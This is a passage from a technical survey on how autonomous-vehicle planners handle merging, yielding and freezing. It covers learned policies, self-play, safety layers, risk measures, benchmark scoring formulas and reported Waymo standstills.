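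A common way to reduce variance is to subtract a baseline, such as the average score in similar situations. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that estimating the baseline would be just as unreliable. Their argument depends on accidents being as rare in training as on the road. Engineers can make accidents more frequent in training by starting many simulated drives just before a likely collision, but they then have to know in advance which dangerous situations matter.

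### Learned desires and a fixed planner

In the 2016 paper, a learned policy chooses "desires", and a planner that isn't learned turns them into a trajectory under hard constraints, so safety doesn't depend on the learning. The paper applies this method to a double merge, where two roads run side by side for a short distance and then separate, and drivers on each side may need to cross to the other.

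The desires consist of a target speed, a sideways position and a label for every nearby car. Positions can be in the middle of a lane or on the line between two lanes. There are three labels:

- **Give way:** the ego vehicle should reach the point where the two paths meet at least half a second after the other car.
- **Take way:** it should get there at least half a second before the other car.
- **Offset:** the paths should not meet, and the ego vehicle should keep its distance.

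The planner converts each label into a cost. If t_ego and t_other are the times at which the two cars would reach the meeting point, then

cost of "give way" = max(0, t_other − t_ego + 0.5)

cost of "take way" = max(0, t_ego − t_other + 0.5)

If the ego vehicle would arrive after 0.8 seconds and the other car after 0.7, "give way" carries a penalty of 0.4, which the planner can remove by arriving 0.4 seconds later. "Take way" carries a penalty of 0.6 and favours speeding up. The planner adds these penalties to those for speed, position and smoothness, and looks for the trajectory with the lowest total. Whatever the labels, the trajectory must never leave the road or pass close to where another car is predicted to be at about that time.

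With eight nearby cars, there are 6,561 combinations of labels alone. The policy therefore makes a series of small decisions, which the paper calls an options graph:

1. It determines whether the car is in the merging area or still approaching it.
2. It decides whether to change lanes.
3. If so, it chooses "go", "push" or "stay".
4. It chooses to keep the same speed, accelerate or decelerate.
5. It labels the other cars one at a time.

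One of the policy's basic choices, "push", is a form of probing for when the car needs to change lanes but can't yet. It sets the desired position to the line between the lanes, so the car moves partway over and drivers in the next lane can respond. The graph also reduces variance, which grows with the number of steps between an action and its result. A double merge takes about 250 steps of a tenth of a second, but the policy can learn to label cars from episodes of 20 to 30 steps.

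Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first trained the policy to imitate human drivers, then improved it through self-play, in which a policy trains in simulation against copies or earlier versions of itself. They divided the simulated cars into two groups. One group's policy stayed fixed while the other group learned to drive among those cars. When learning levelled off, the groups swapped roles, and this continued for 10 rounds. The reward depended on the success and smoothness of the merge and on the comfort of people in the other vehicles.

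They call the result "a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment", because it relied on proprietary software and data. They published videos but no success rates or comparisons with other methods. The paper's lasting contribution is the division of labour, for which RSS later provided precise safety conditions.

Even with that division, the planner still treats other cars as moving obstacles, because it checks its hard constraints against their predicted paths. The problem is limited because the planned trajectory covers only one second, which gives forecasts little time to spread, and because "push" can get a driver to drop back, after which the next forecast includes a larger gap.

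### Merging among simulated drivers

Later studies did publish numbers, and all of them depend on how the simulated drivers decide whether to yield. Bouton and colleagues gave each driver a cooperation level c between 0 and 1. A driver slows down for the merging car if

merging car's time to the merge point < c × driver's own time to the merge point

Both arrival times assume constant speed. A driver with c = 1 yields whenever the merging car would get there first. One with c = 0.5 who is 4 seconds away yields only if the merging car is less than 2 seconds away, and one with c = 0 ignores it. A stationary car has no arrival time under this rule, so the policy must get the merging car moving before any driver will slow down for it.

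The test traffic was 10 to 14 cars on 150 metres of road, driving at about 5 metres per second, with some gaps below 2 metres. Bouton and colleagues ran 1,000 merges for each method and counted a run as a time-out if the car had not merged within 50 seconds. A policy that received only positions and speeds collided in 2 per cent of runs. Adding a belief about each driver's cooperation reduced this to about 0.6 per cent, as low as when the policy was given the true cooperation levels.

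The baselines were planners that simulate many possible futures while driving, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. One planner knew every driver's cooperation level and had no collisions, but it still timed out a significant number of times, probably because it had only half a second to compute each decision. Three others each assumed a single cooperation level for all drivers, and all had far more collisions than the learned policies. The planner that assumed full cooperation was fast, while the one that assumed none was the slowest of all and timed out the most. The learned policies timed out much less often than any planner. But none of the planners updated its beliefs about the drivers during the merge, so the study doesn't show that learning is better than the belief planning described earlier.

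Saxena, Bae and colleagues (2019), in *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set a harder task. The ego vehicle had to change lanes within 5 to 40 metres of a dead end, among 60 cars, each 4 metres long, with gaps of 0.5 to 3 metres between them. Five times a second, each simulated driver decided at random whether to slow down for a car moving into its lane, and more cooperative drivers were more likely to do so. To avoid a jerky ride, the policy controlled how quickly the steering angle and acceleration changed, rather than setting them directly. It learned to probe the target lane repeatedly.

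The planner trained by reinforcement learning had to change lanes within 40 seconds and then stay in the new lane for 5 seconds. It succeeded in 87 to 90.5 per cent of runs, depending on the mix of drivers, and in 80 to 87 per cent when half the other cars also stopped and started at intervals. Two versions of a conventional planner that assumed constant speeds succeeded in only 18 to 36 per cent. Saxena and colleagues found that such planners crashed if they checked too little of each planned path for collisions, and froze if they checked too much. Rule-based drivers rarely started to change lanes.

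A third baseline, which combined a conventional planner with a neural network that predicted other cars' movements, came much closer, succeeding in 81 to 99 per cent of the stop-and-go runs. Its test was easier, because it only had to enter the lane, and it took 24 to 29 seconds, compared with 16 to 18 for the learned policy. Still, its success suggests that much of the learned policy's lead over the simple planners may come from accounting for how traffic behaves, which a planner can also do. The study counts collisions, time-outs and running out of road together as failures, so a failure rate of 10 to 20 per cent could be mostly freezing or mostly crashes.

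### Training against copies

A policy trained against cars that follow fixed rules may learn only how to beat those rules. *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play* (Tang, 2020) measured this in a double merge with up to about ten other cars. The reward for a merge was 100, and the penalty for a collision rose from 100 to 500 during training.

At first, the other drivers followed rules for keeping their distance and accepting gaps. Tang then trained the policy in two stages of self-play, among a mix of rule-based drivers, earlier policies and copies of the current one. The table shows the percentage of 250 test runs that succeeded and, in brackets, the percentage that ended in a collision.

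| Driver tested | Among rule-based drivers | Half rule-based, half first learned policy | Among all types, including its own copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 62.8 (0.8) | – | – |
| Learned among rule-based drivers | 94.8 (4.0) | 77.2 (12.4) | – |
| After one stage of self-play | 96.0 (3.6) | 91.2 (4.4) | – |
| After two stages of self-play | 93.2 (6.0) | 94.8 (4.8) | 98.2 (1.4) |

The rule-based driver neither merged nor collided in more than a third of its runs. The policy trained among rule-based drivers merged far more often, but when half the traffic changed, its success rate fell by 18 percentage points and its collision rate tripled. Self-play largely corrected both problems.

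Tang's main improvement, from 63 to 98 per cent, compares different drivers in different traffic. The final policy reached 98 per cent in traffic where copies of itself drove 40 per cent of the cars. Among the original rule-based drivers, it did no better than the policy without self-play and had collisions in 6 per cent of runs. Self-play made the policy less dependent on one kind of driver, but the final figure partly measures how well it drives among its own copies.

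On a narrow street, getting along with a copy is harder, because both cars may do the same thing. In the study by Killing and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, two cars approached each other between rows of parked cars. Each could keep going, pull into a gap or stop in the shared lane. While the two were near each other, the reward was proportional to

(1 − c) × own speed + c × other car's speed

where c ranged from 0 for a selfish car to 0.5 for one that valued both speeds equally. Neither car could observe the other's c.

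| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pull over when the other car is within 90 metres | 89.1% |
| Aim for the farthest gap the car can reach in time | 96.4% |
| Learned policy against itself | 99.1% |
| Learned policy against policies from other training runs | 99.05% |

The rule-based methods failed mostly when the street looked nearly the same from both ends, giving both cars the same options. The learned policies could settle which car went first even when both had identical software and the same c. Killing and colleagues think this is because the policies respond to small details of the other car's movement. The policies also choose their actions partly at random, which can break a tie. The failure rates here also combine crashes and time-outs.

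Aupperlee (2021) wrote in *CMU Researchers Develop Algorithm to Help Autonomous Vehicles Navigate Busy Streets* that an overly cooperative driver, who always pulls over for oncoming traffic, "may never make it down the street". The CMU algorithm had run only in simulation when the article was published.

*Reinforcement Learning based Negotiation-aware Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), by Wang, Zhuang and colleagues at Huawei, addresses a similar problem by keeping a conventional planner and adding a learned policy that chooses whether the planner predicts the other car's motion 0, 2, 4 or 6 seconds ahead. The planner drives more assertively with a short prediction, which contains fewer future conflicts, and holds back with a long one. In simulation, when the other car was closer to the narrow stretch and driving aggressively, planners with a fixed prediction length got stuck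 and ran out of time, while the learned version gave way early and then went through. The team also drove a real autonomous vehicle through a narrow lane on a campus, but published only a video, without success or collision rates.

### Self-play over a billion kilometres

Tang's training covered about 278 hours of driving. In 2025, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without any human driving data. Their simulator, Gigaflow, produces 42 years of driving experience per hour on a computer with eight graphics processors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation and achieved the best results to date on three driving benchmarks.

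In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to build a similar system that they could eventually use in Tartu, Estonia. Their policies drove every moving car on a map of the city. As in Gigaflow, each car had different reward weights, so some prioritised avoiding collisions above all else and others largely ignored them. The reward also included a small bonus for moving faster than 2.5 metres per second.

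On three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator, Gigaflow completed 97 to 99 per cent of the distance and never became blocked. The better of the two policies from Tartu completed 67 to 84 per cent. It had about a tenth as many adjustable parameters as Gigaflow's and had never trained on CARLA's roads, so the comparison doesn't show that self-play caused the gap. The Tartu policies became blocked in 17 per cent of scenarios. In one common case, the ego vehicle pulled out to pass a car while another was coming towards it, and both braked and never moved again. Sisask and colleagues attribute some of the failures to the policies relying too much on other vehicles to cooperate. During training, the oncoming car would have had the same policy and might have helped to clear the road, but CARLA's scripted cars did not.

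The policies also learned to settle which car went first, but not by the rule that human drivers would expect. In 63 test scenes, one car approached on a main road and the other from a side road where it had to give way. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road yielded in 59 per cent of cases. When Sisask and colleagues hid the give-way lines from the policy, the order changed in only one scene.

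One cause is that the reward contained no penalty for ignoring a give-way line. The policy did lose reward for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the car's own lane, so the car sometimes drove round the end of it through the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues consider the collision rates too high for real traffic and the obedience to traffic rules too inconsistent.

*Pictura* (2026) points out that most self-play policies also receive exact information about every car, which on-board sensors can hardly supply. Newer projects try to close such gaps. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains on camera-like images instead, and *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, each with its own way of moving.

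### When real drivers yield less often

A policy trained to negotiate in simulation learns how often the simulated drivers give way. Suppose 2 per cent of them refuse to let the car in, and one refusal in 20 leads to a crash. This gives the 0.1 per cent crash chance in the earlier merging example. If 20 per cent of real drivers refuse, the chance rises to 1 per cent. With a crash penalty of 1,000, the average score for merging falls from about 0 to −9, far below the −0.6 for waiting. The policy would still try to merge, because it stopped learning when training ended.

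Simulated drivers can be too willing to yield, and this is easy to overlook. In the lane-change study, even the most aggressive drivers always slowed for a car that had got directly in front of them. A policy can learn from this that other cars will yield once it has edged into their lane. Tang warns that if simulated drivers always yield, a policy will learn to exploit them by being "ultra aggressive". A policy can also end up too cautious. If real drivers yield to a smaller movement than the simulated ones do, it may not recognize that they are letting it merge. If they expect a clearer signal, it may keep waiting for them to yield.

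Training with more varied partners makes a policy less dependent on any one driving habit. In *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2020) trained a series of policies, each among drivers that could use any of the earlier, simpler ones. They found that standard reinforcement learning could not learn a good strategy for gaps of about 2 metres. The narrow-street policies passed a useful check, which was to test them with unfamiliar partners. But those partners were trained with the same algorithm and the same kinds of reward, so they differed less from the training partners than a human driver would.

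Human driving data can keep the policy closer to how people drive. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies divergence from human behaviour as a main obstacle to using self-play on real roads, because policies that diverge may be unable to coordinate safely with people. It rewards the policy for acting as a separate model trained on human driving would. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues used only 30 minutes of recorded driving to keep the policy close to human habits while it learned through self-play. This should help most with common conventions, such as who goes first at a junction, since half an hour of driving will contain few examples of a driver refusing at the last moment to let another car in.

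Companies are adopting the method too. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, writes that yielding to merging vehicles emerges from self-play without anyone programming it. Tartu's policies also learned to interact with each other in simulation without collisions, but such results provide little evidence about whether a human driver will yield to the truck.

### How a hard safety layer can bring freezing back

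Bouton and colleagues concluded in 2019 that their policies would need a separate safety mechanism before anyone could use them, and Saxena and colleagues suggested an "overseer" to check each action. Either safeguard can stop a policy from relying on drivers who may not yield, but it can also block the moves that the policy learned in order to avoid freezing.

Kamran, Ren and Lauer (2021), in *High-level Decisions from a Safe Maneuver Catalog with Reinforcement Learning*, built safety constraints into their planner from the start. The planner checks whether the ego vehicle could go first even in the worst case, and if so, the vehicle goes. Otherwise, it must be able to stop before the conflict zone, where the two paths meet. The learned policy only chooses how to approach: keep up speed in case an opening appears, slow down comfortably, or hold a constant speed and decide later.

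The simulated drivers either stopped for the ego vehicle or ignored it. The baselines used the same safe planner as the learned policy but approached in a fixed or random way, and neither they nor the learned policy had any collisions. Learning to recognise cooperative drivers saved time mainly when there were many of them. When traffic averaged 8 metres per second and 70 per cent of drivers cooperated, the learned policy took 9.4 seconds to cross, compared with 12.8 for a planner with a neutral setting. When only 10 per cent cooperated, the times were 13.3 and 13.8 seconds. Always keeping up speed was slightly faster than the learned policy but caused much harsher braking.

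Kamran and colleagues report no time-out rate, but their worst-case assumptions could leave the ego vehicle stuck. The planner assumes the nearest approaching car may accelerate at 4 metres per second squared up to 15 metres per second, and the ego vehicle must leave the conflict zone half a second before that car could arrive. Suppose the ego vehicle has stopped at the edge of the zone, must travel 10 metres to clear it and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. Clearing the zone would take 3.2 seconds, or 3.7 with the margin.

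| Situation | Distance the other car must be from the zone |
|---|---|
| Ego vehicle stationary, other car approaching at 5 m/s | 42 m |
| Ego vehicle stationary, other driver has stopped | 27 m |
| Ego vehicle rolling at 8 m/s, 8 m before the zone, other driver has stopped | 11 m |

Even when another driver stops 15 metres away to let the ego vehicle through, which is all a human would expect, the planner keeps the ego vehicle waiting because that driver might accelerate hard at any moment. Once the ego vehicle is stationary, no policy can change this by choosing a better approach. The last row shows that approaching at speed helps because a moving car clears the zone sooner, so the yielding driver doesn't have to stop as far away.

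Training with the safety layer in place at least lets the policy learn which approaches the layer will allow. If engineers add the layer afterwards, the policy may keep attempting moves that the layer blocks, leaving the vehicle stationary in positions the policy never encountered in training. Engineers can also relax the worst-case assumption. If the planner assumed that a stopped driver will stay stopped for one more second, the required distance in the second row would fall from 27 to 14 metres and the ego vehicle could accept the offer, but its safety during that second would depend on the other driver staying stopped.

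## Setting and measuring the balance between safety and progress

Whether a planner should assume a stopped driver will stay put depends on how much risk is worth taking to merge. Engineers have to decide this and build their answer into the planner as a limit, a penalty or a ranking.

A hypothetical merge shows how these differ. A car waits at the end of its lane to enter a full lane where all the gaps are alike. Its planner forecasts 1,000 equally likely futures for entering the next gap. In 990 of them, the driver behind slows in good time. In 9, the driver has to brake hard, which the engineers score as a loss of 10. In 1, the cars collide, which they score as a loss of 100. Waiting carries no risk, but each second of delay adds a loss of 0.01.

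### Limits and prices

The strictest hard constraint covers everything that could happen:

distance to every other vehicle ≥ d_min, in every possible future

The one collision in 1,000 rules out this gap and every gap like it, so the car never enters. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) calls such control "excessively conservative" when some of the drivers' actions are very unlikely. Constraints that cover only the predicted paths are looser, but Naumann and colleagues report that an earlier planner of this kind was still over-cautious and sometimes drove like someone just starting driving lessons.

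A weighted cost puts a price on risk:

expected loss + 0.01 × expected delay in seconds

Entering has an expected loss of 0.001 × 100 + 0.009 × 10 = 0.19. Each second of delay has a loss of 0.01, so the car should enter if it would otherwise wait more than 19 seconds. However, a planner that looks only 5 seconds ahead counts only 5 seconds of delay, a loss of 0.05, and chooses to wait. It repeats this calculation in every planning cycle, so the car can freeze even without a hard constraint. To avoid this, the planner has to estimate the whole remaining wait.

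Engineers can also cap the probability of a collision, which they call a chance constraint:

P(collision at any time during the plan) ≤ ε

The car may enter if ε, the cap on collision probability, is 0.2 per cent, but not if it is 0.05 per cent, in which case it stays where it is while the lane is full. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) applies such a cap to the whole planned trajectory and notes that the guarantee holds only for the prediction model's estimate of what others will do. The cap also applies to each plan separately, so risk still accumulates over many merges. If each merge has a 0.1 per cent chance of a collision, the chance of at least one in 1,000 merges is 63 per cent.

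Planners often replace the exact probability of a collision with an upper bound that is easier to compute. Mustafa, de Groot and colleagues (2023) explain in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* that this makes planners overly cautious, because the real risk may be far below the allowed limit. Suppose the cars collide in only one predicted future, which has a probability of 0.1 per cent, and overlap for five time steps. A planner that adds up the collision probabilities for every step counts that future five times and gets 0.5 per cent. Mustafa and colleagues propose evaluating the risk of each plan more closely and choosing the least cautious one below the limit.

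A cap on probability treats a scrape and a fatal crash alike. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, takes severity into account by averaging the loss over a chosen share of the worst outcomes:

average loss over the worst 1 per cent of futures ≤ limit

In the example, the worst 1 per cent is ten futures, with an average loss of (100 + 9 × 10) / 10 = 19. If the car crept in so slowly that the collision scored only 20, the average would be 11. A limit of 15 allows the slow merge and forbids the fast one, although both have the same collision probability. Value at risk, the smallest loss within that worst 1 per cent, is 10 in both cases, so it does not distinguish the two merges.

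Another common measure adds a penalty for variance to the average cost. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) shows that this measure can make a robot prefer a controller that does worse whatever happens. Suppose merging costs either 1 or 9, with equal chances, and waiting always costs 10. Merging has an average of 5 and a variance of 16, so it scores 21. Waiting has no variance and scores 10, so the planner waits even though merging would have a lower cost in both cases.

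A CVaR limit can also freeze the car if every gap exceeds it. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that demanding zero risk at every step may leave no permissible action. It requires CVaR ≤ ν and lets the planner raise ν above zero, at a penalty, up to a fixed maximum. Wang and colleagues' planner instead relaxes its limit as it learns about the other driver.

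Safety limits can also be used to train a learned policy. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) trains a policy to maximize reward while keeping penalties for collisions and risky moves below a limit that depends on the chosen risk level. The reward is reduced when the car drives much more slowly than the traffic, which discourages the policy from sitting still.

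### Ranking the rules

Engineers can also rank their aims instead of pricing them. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the method that the company nuTonomy used for its self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome breaks it, such as the time a car spends above the speed limit. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if

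for every rule that x breaks more than y, x breaks some higher-ranked rule less than y

Because the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing a double line, a car that can't stop in time for an obstacle may cross the line to avoid it. No outcome is forbidden outright, so the planner can still choose the least bad option when all of them are bad.

In one of the paper's examples, an obstacle blocks the car's lane. The car can stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane or cross the lane boundary. The highest-ranked rule penalises being blocked, so passing the obstacle either way is better than stopping. The car squeezes past if lane keeping ranks above clearance, and crosses the boundary if clearance ranks higher.

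That example has no other traffic and no collision rule. At a merge, the collision rule would rank above the blockage rule, and a strict ranking then works like an infinite price. Entering has a 0.1 per cent chance of a collision and waiting has none, so the car waits however long it takes. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* avoids this by giving each rule its own risk measure and threshold. It compares plans by their excess risk,

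e = max(0, q − γ)

where q is the risk of breaking the rule and γ is the threshold. All plans below the threshold tie, and the next rule decides between them. With a CVaR threshold of 20 for collisions, entering (19) ties with waiting (0). If the next rule penalises blockage, the car enters. If it penalises any risk of making the driver behind brake hard, the car waits.

Someone still has to choose the order of priorities and the thresholds. Censi and colleagues would prefer that national regulations set the priorities after public debate and that developers settle whatever remains ambiguous.

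### Relaxing a rule after a wait

A simpler remedy is to use a timer to relax the planner's constraints. For example, the planner might require 5 metres of clearance for the first minute and then accept 2. Cornell's Skynet had relaxed its constraints in a similar way before its 2007 collision with Talos.

The main danger of relaxing the rule after a set time is that waiting doesn't make the move safer. A gap that is too short before the timer runs out is still too short afterwards. The rule is also relaxed whether the car is waiting for a false obstacle, an unyielding driver or a half-hidden pedestrian. When Cheng and colleagues used a timer to detect deadlocks, most of the detections were wrong. Other road users may also have concluded during the wait that the car isn't going to move, and one of them may be passing in front of it when the time runs out.

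A penalty for delay can have the same effect if it includes time already spent waiting. In the example, the planner would accept an expected loss of 0.19 after 19 seconds and 1.9 after 190 seconds. But entering can't recover the lost time, so past waiting matters only as evidence of how much longer the wait will last. If forty drivers in a row have refused to make room, the wait will probably be long, but that doesn't justify accepting ever more risk.

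A timer is less risky if it triggers an action such as edging forward at walking pace, taking another route or calling a remote operator, rather than changing the collision limit.

### What the measures leave out

Engineers then have to test what a setting does to both safety and progress. The usual measures each leave something out:

- The collision rate is the share of runs that end in a crash, whether it is a scrape or a serious one.
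- The success rate is the share of runs that finish in time without a crash. It treats crashes and time-outs as equally bad.
- The time-out rate is the share of runs that run out of time. It depends on the time allowed, which differs from study to study.
- The average waiting time looks too short if it covers only successful runs, because it then leaves out every run in which the car froze.
- Braking imposed on others is how hard the driver behind had to brake. It reveals merges that succeeded only because somebody else prevented a crash, but few of the studies described so far report it.

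Suppose two planners each attempt 1,000 merges, with these invented results:

| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0 | 5 |
| Time-outs | 300 | 20 |
| Successful merges | 700 | 975 |

B has a much higher success rate than A (97.5 per cent against 70), but A has a lower collision rate. Choosing B means accepting 5 collisions to avoid 280 time-outs, or one collision for every 56 time-outs avoided. B is therefore the better choice only if a collision is less than 56 times as bad as a time-out. This might be true of scrapes at walking pace, but hardly of crashes that injure people.

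Average waiting times can also mislead, because they depend on whether time-outs are counted. If A's successful merges take 10 seconds on average and each time-out takes 60, A's average is 10 seconds without the time-outs and 25 with them.

A's record also doesn't show that it never crashes. If its true collision rate is p, the chance of no collisions in 1,000 independent merges is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent, so at 95 per cent confidence the rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000. After n merges without a collision, the upper limit is about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, A would need about 300,000 merges without a collision, but the result would apply only to the kind of traffic in the test.

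B is probably less safe than A. If both had the same collision rate, the chance of all five collisions happening to B would be 1 in 32. But the size of the difference is uncertain. If the true rates were 0.3 per cent for A and 0.5 per cent for B, choosing B would cause one extra collision for every 140 time-outs avoided, rather than for every 56.

### Can a car that never moves score well?

Public benchmarks combine such measures into one score, and their formulas determine whether freezing pays. In a closed-loop benchmark, the simulator carries out the planner's commands, and each new situation depends on what the car did before. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, introduced a widely used one called nuPlan, which starts from recordings of human driving in four cities. Its closed-loop score is

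multipliers × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 4 × speed limit + 2 × comfort) / 16

The multipliers reduce the score, in most cases to zero, if the car causes a collision, leaves the road, drives into oncoming traffic or makes too little progress. According to *Driving is a Game* (2025), the car must make at least 20 per cent of the human driver's progress. A car that never moves therefore scores zero whenever the human driver made progress.

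A car that barely moves can score well. If it makes 20 per cent of the human's progress and gets full marks for everything else, it scores (5 + 1 + 4 + 2) / 16, or 75 per cent. A car that covers the whole distance but comes too close to a collision at one point loses all its marks for time to collision and scores 69 per cent. Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics reward conservative driving.

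nuPlan also doesn't penalise the car when another vehicle runs into it from behind or hits it while it is stationary. *nuReasoning* (2026), a newer benchmark, likewise exempts contacts while the car is stopped. This is reasonable when the other cars replay a recording, because they can't brake for a car that wasn't there. But it also hides crashes that a needless stop would cause.

Other benchmarks built on nuPlan are stricter. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) describes interPlan, in which a car that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero. *nuPlan-R* (2025) adds the share of scenarios in which the car gets more than half the maximum score on every core measure. A car that made 20 per cent progress would fall below that threshold.

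Standing still earns the most in NAVSIM, which isn't a closed-loop benchmark. As *NAVSIM* (2024) explains, the planner commits to one 4-second trajectory, and the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. The score is

no at-fault collision × stays on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

By this formula, a car that starts at rest and stays there can score 7/12, or 58 per cent. A baseline that simply holds its speed and direction averages 22 per cent on the benchmark's difficult scenes, and human drivers average 95 per cent. The second version of the score, described in *Latent-WAM* (2026), adds points for lane keeping and a second comfort measure. A stationary car can earn these too, which raises its possible score to 11/16, or 69 per cent. *ReactDrive* (2026), for example, still uses the original weights.

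| Benchmark | How progress counts | Highest score for a car that never moves |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | Zero below 20% of the human's progress | 0, if the human made headway |
| NAVSIM, version 1 | 5 of 12 points | 58% |
| NAVSIM, version 2 | 5 of 16 points | 69% |
| HUGSIM | Multiplies the score by the share of the route completed | 0 |
| CARLA Leaderboard | Multiplies the score by the share of the route completed | 0 |

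The CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking based on the CARLA simulator, also ends a route if the car does nothing for 180 seconds, according to *SimLingo* (2025). Yet for years its formula rewarded driving a short way and then stopping for good, as Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, showed. The expected score is roughly

100 × x × I^(xL)

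Here x is the share of the route completed, L is its length in kilometres and I is the factor by which infractions reduce the score per kilometre. The score grows in proportion to distance, but each kilometre also multiplies it by I, so it peaks after −1/ln(I) kilometres. Their own model had an I of 0.43, so its best distance was 1.18 kilometres on a route about 10 kilometres long.

In one test, stopping early raised the model's score from 0.96 to 5.10 but cut the share of the distance it completed from 69 to 11 per cent. No leading entry in the ranking had completed more than about 18 per cent. Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed applying the factor I once instead of once per kilometre, so that the score always rises with distance. More recent work, such as *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), uses a corrected formula.

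Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared the published scores of eight driving models on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. NAVSIM's progress score (rank correlation 0.83) predicted the Bench2Drive ranking better than its collision score did (0.45). SafeDrive had the best collision score but fell from third place on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute to penalties for slow driving.

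That explanation is doubtful. The Bench2Drive scores in the comparison come from a version of the rules that reports slow driving separately. Two models that overtook SafeDrive had made less progress than it on NAVSIM. The two correlations are also uncertain because they are based on only eight models.

### Stopping as the default

The merging example treated waiting as free of risk, as do most of the planners described so far. There are good reasons for this. A stationary car adds no kinetic energy to a crash, and Censi and colleagues suggest measuring harm by the kinetic energy transferred to people's bodies. The car can also stop waiting at any time but can't undo a collision, and waiting gives its sensors or a remote operator time to resolve a doubt. The fixed-margin planner that Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu tested had a low collision rate, which also seems to favour waiting, but each simulation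 had only two vehicles, so a stopped car couldn't be hit from behind.

Researchers writing in The Conversation argue against stopping as the default. In their video recordings, self-driving cars most often responded to unusual situations by halting on the road, sometimes for trivial reasons such as a slightly misplaced traffic cone or a driver slow to enter a four-way stop. The researchers note that a halted car blocks traffic and can itself be a hazard, especially in front of a fire engine. Their recordings show that needless stops happen, but they don't report how often anyone is harmed. They also mention a case that supports staying stopped, in which a Cruise robotaxi stopped after a collision and then dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over.

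The danger of a stop depends on where and how the car makes it. Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed, one second apart, and can brake equally hard. If the front car brakes to a standstill for no reason, the driver behind will hit it unless they start braking within one second. A car already waiting at the end of a merging lane doesn't surprise anyone in this way, but it can still shift risk to the drivers behind, who may swing into the next lane to get past. If two of them collide, a benchmark that counts only the self-driving car's own crashes won't include that collision.

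Traffic law also restricts when and where drivers can stop. The California Vehicle Code forbids drivers to stop in a way that blocks the normal movement of traffic, unless the stop is necessary for safe operation or to comply with the law. Germany's StVO requires road users not to obstruct others more than is unavoidable in the circumstances. When an emergency vehicle approaches with its siren on, California drivers must pull over to the right-hand edge of the road, clear of any junction, before they stop, so halting in the lane doesn't comply.

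The exception for safe operation doesn't settle when a stop is necessary, because a planner that rejects every gap will always classify its own stop as necessary. To judge whether it is, the planner needs to estimate the risk of staying as well as the risk of going. Suppose each second at a standstill in the merging example carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a rear-end crash with a loss of 100. That adds an expected loss of 0.001 per second, so waiting more than 190 seconds would be more dangerous than entering the gap, even with no penalty for the delay itself.

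## What has happened on public roads

Few of the robotaxi standstills reported in the news involved a car waiting for other drivers to make room. Nearly all the well-documented cases concern Waymo, the Alphabet company that grew out of Google's self-driving project. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) put the company's driverless fleet at 4,488 vehicles in November 2026. The table sorts the best-known cases by cause.

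| Cause | Case | What is established |
|---|---|---|
| Yielding without end to other drivers | Google's car at a four-way stop, 2009 | The cause is clear, but this was a test car |
| Robotaxis blocking one another | Three Waymo cars in a narrow San Francisco street, January 2026 | They closed the street; why the first two stopped is unclear |
| Waiting for remote confirmation | San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | Waymo confirmed it |
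| Dark signals | The same power cut | They set off the requests for confirmation |
| Flat batteries | San Francisco gridlock, 4 July 2026 | Several cars ran out of charge and crews towed them |
| Misread police instructions | Waymo recall, November 2026 | A collision followed when something hid the officer from the car |
| Unknown | Two Waymo cars at a traffic light, May 2026 | They stayed put through ten green phases |

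Only endless yielding clearly fits the definition of freezing, and its best-documented case is seventeen years old. The problem hasn't disappeared, since the recordings described in The Conversation include cars that halted because a driver was slow to enter a four-way stop. A car that waits at a dark signal for a person to confirm it can cross also comes close to freezing, because it could often cross without the confirmation.

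### The power cut of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights on major roads. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo cars stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on. The company suspended its service until Sunday evening. One resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his home and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them to pick him up.

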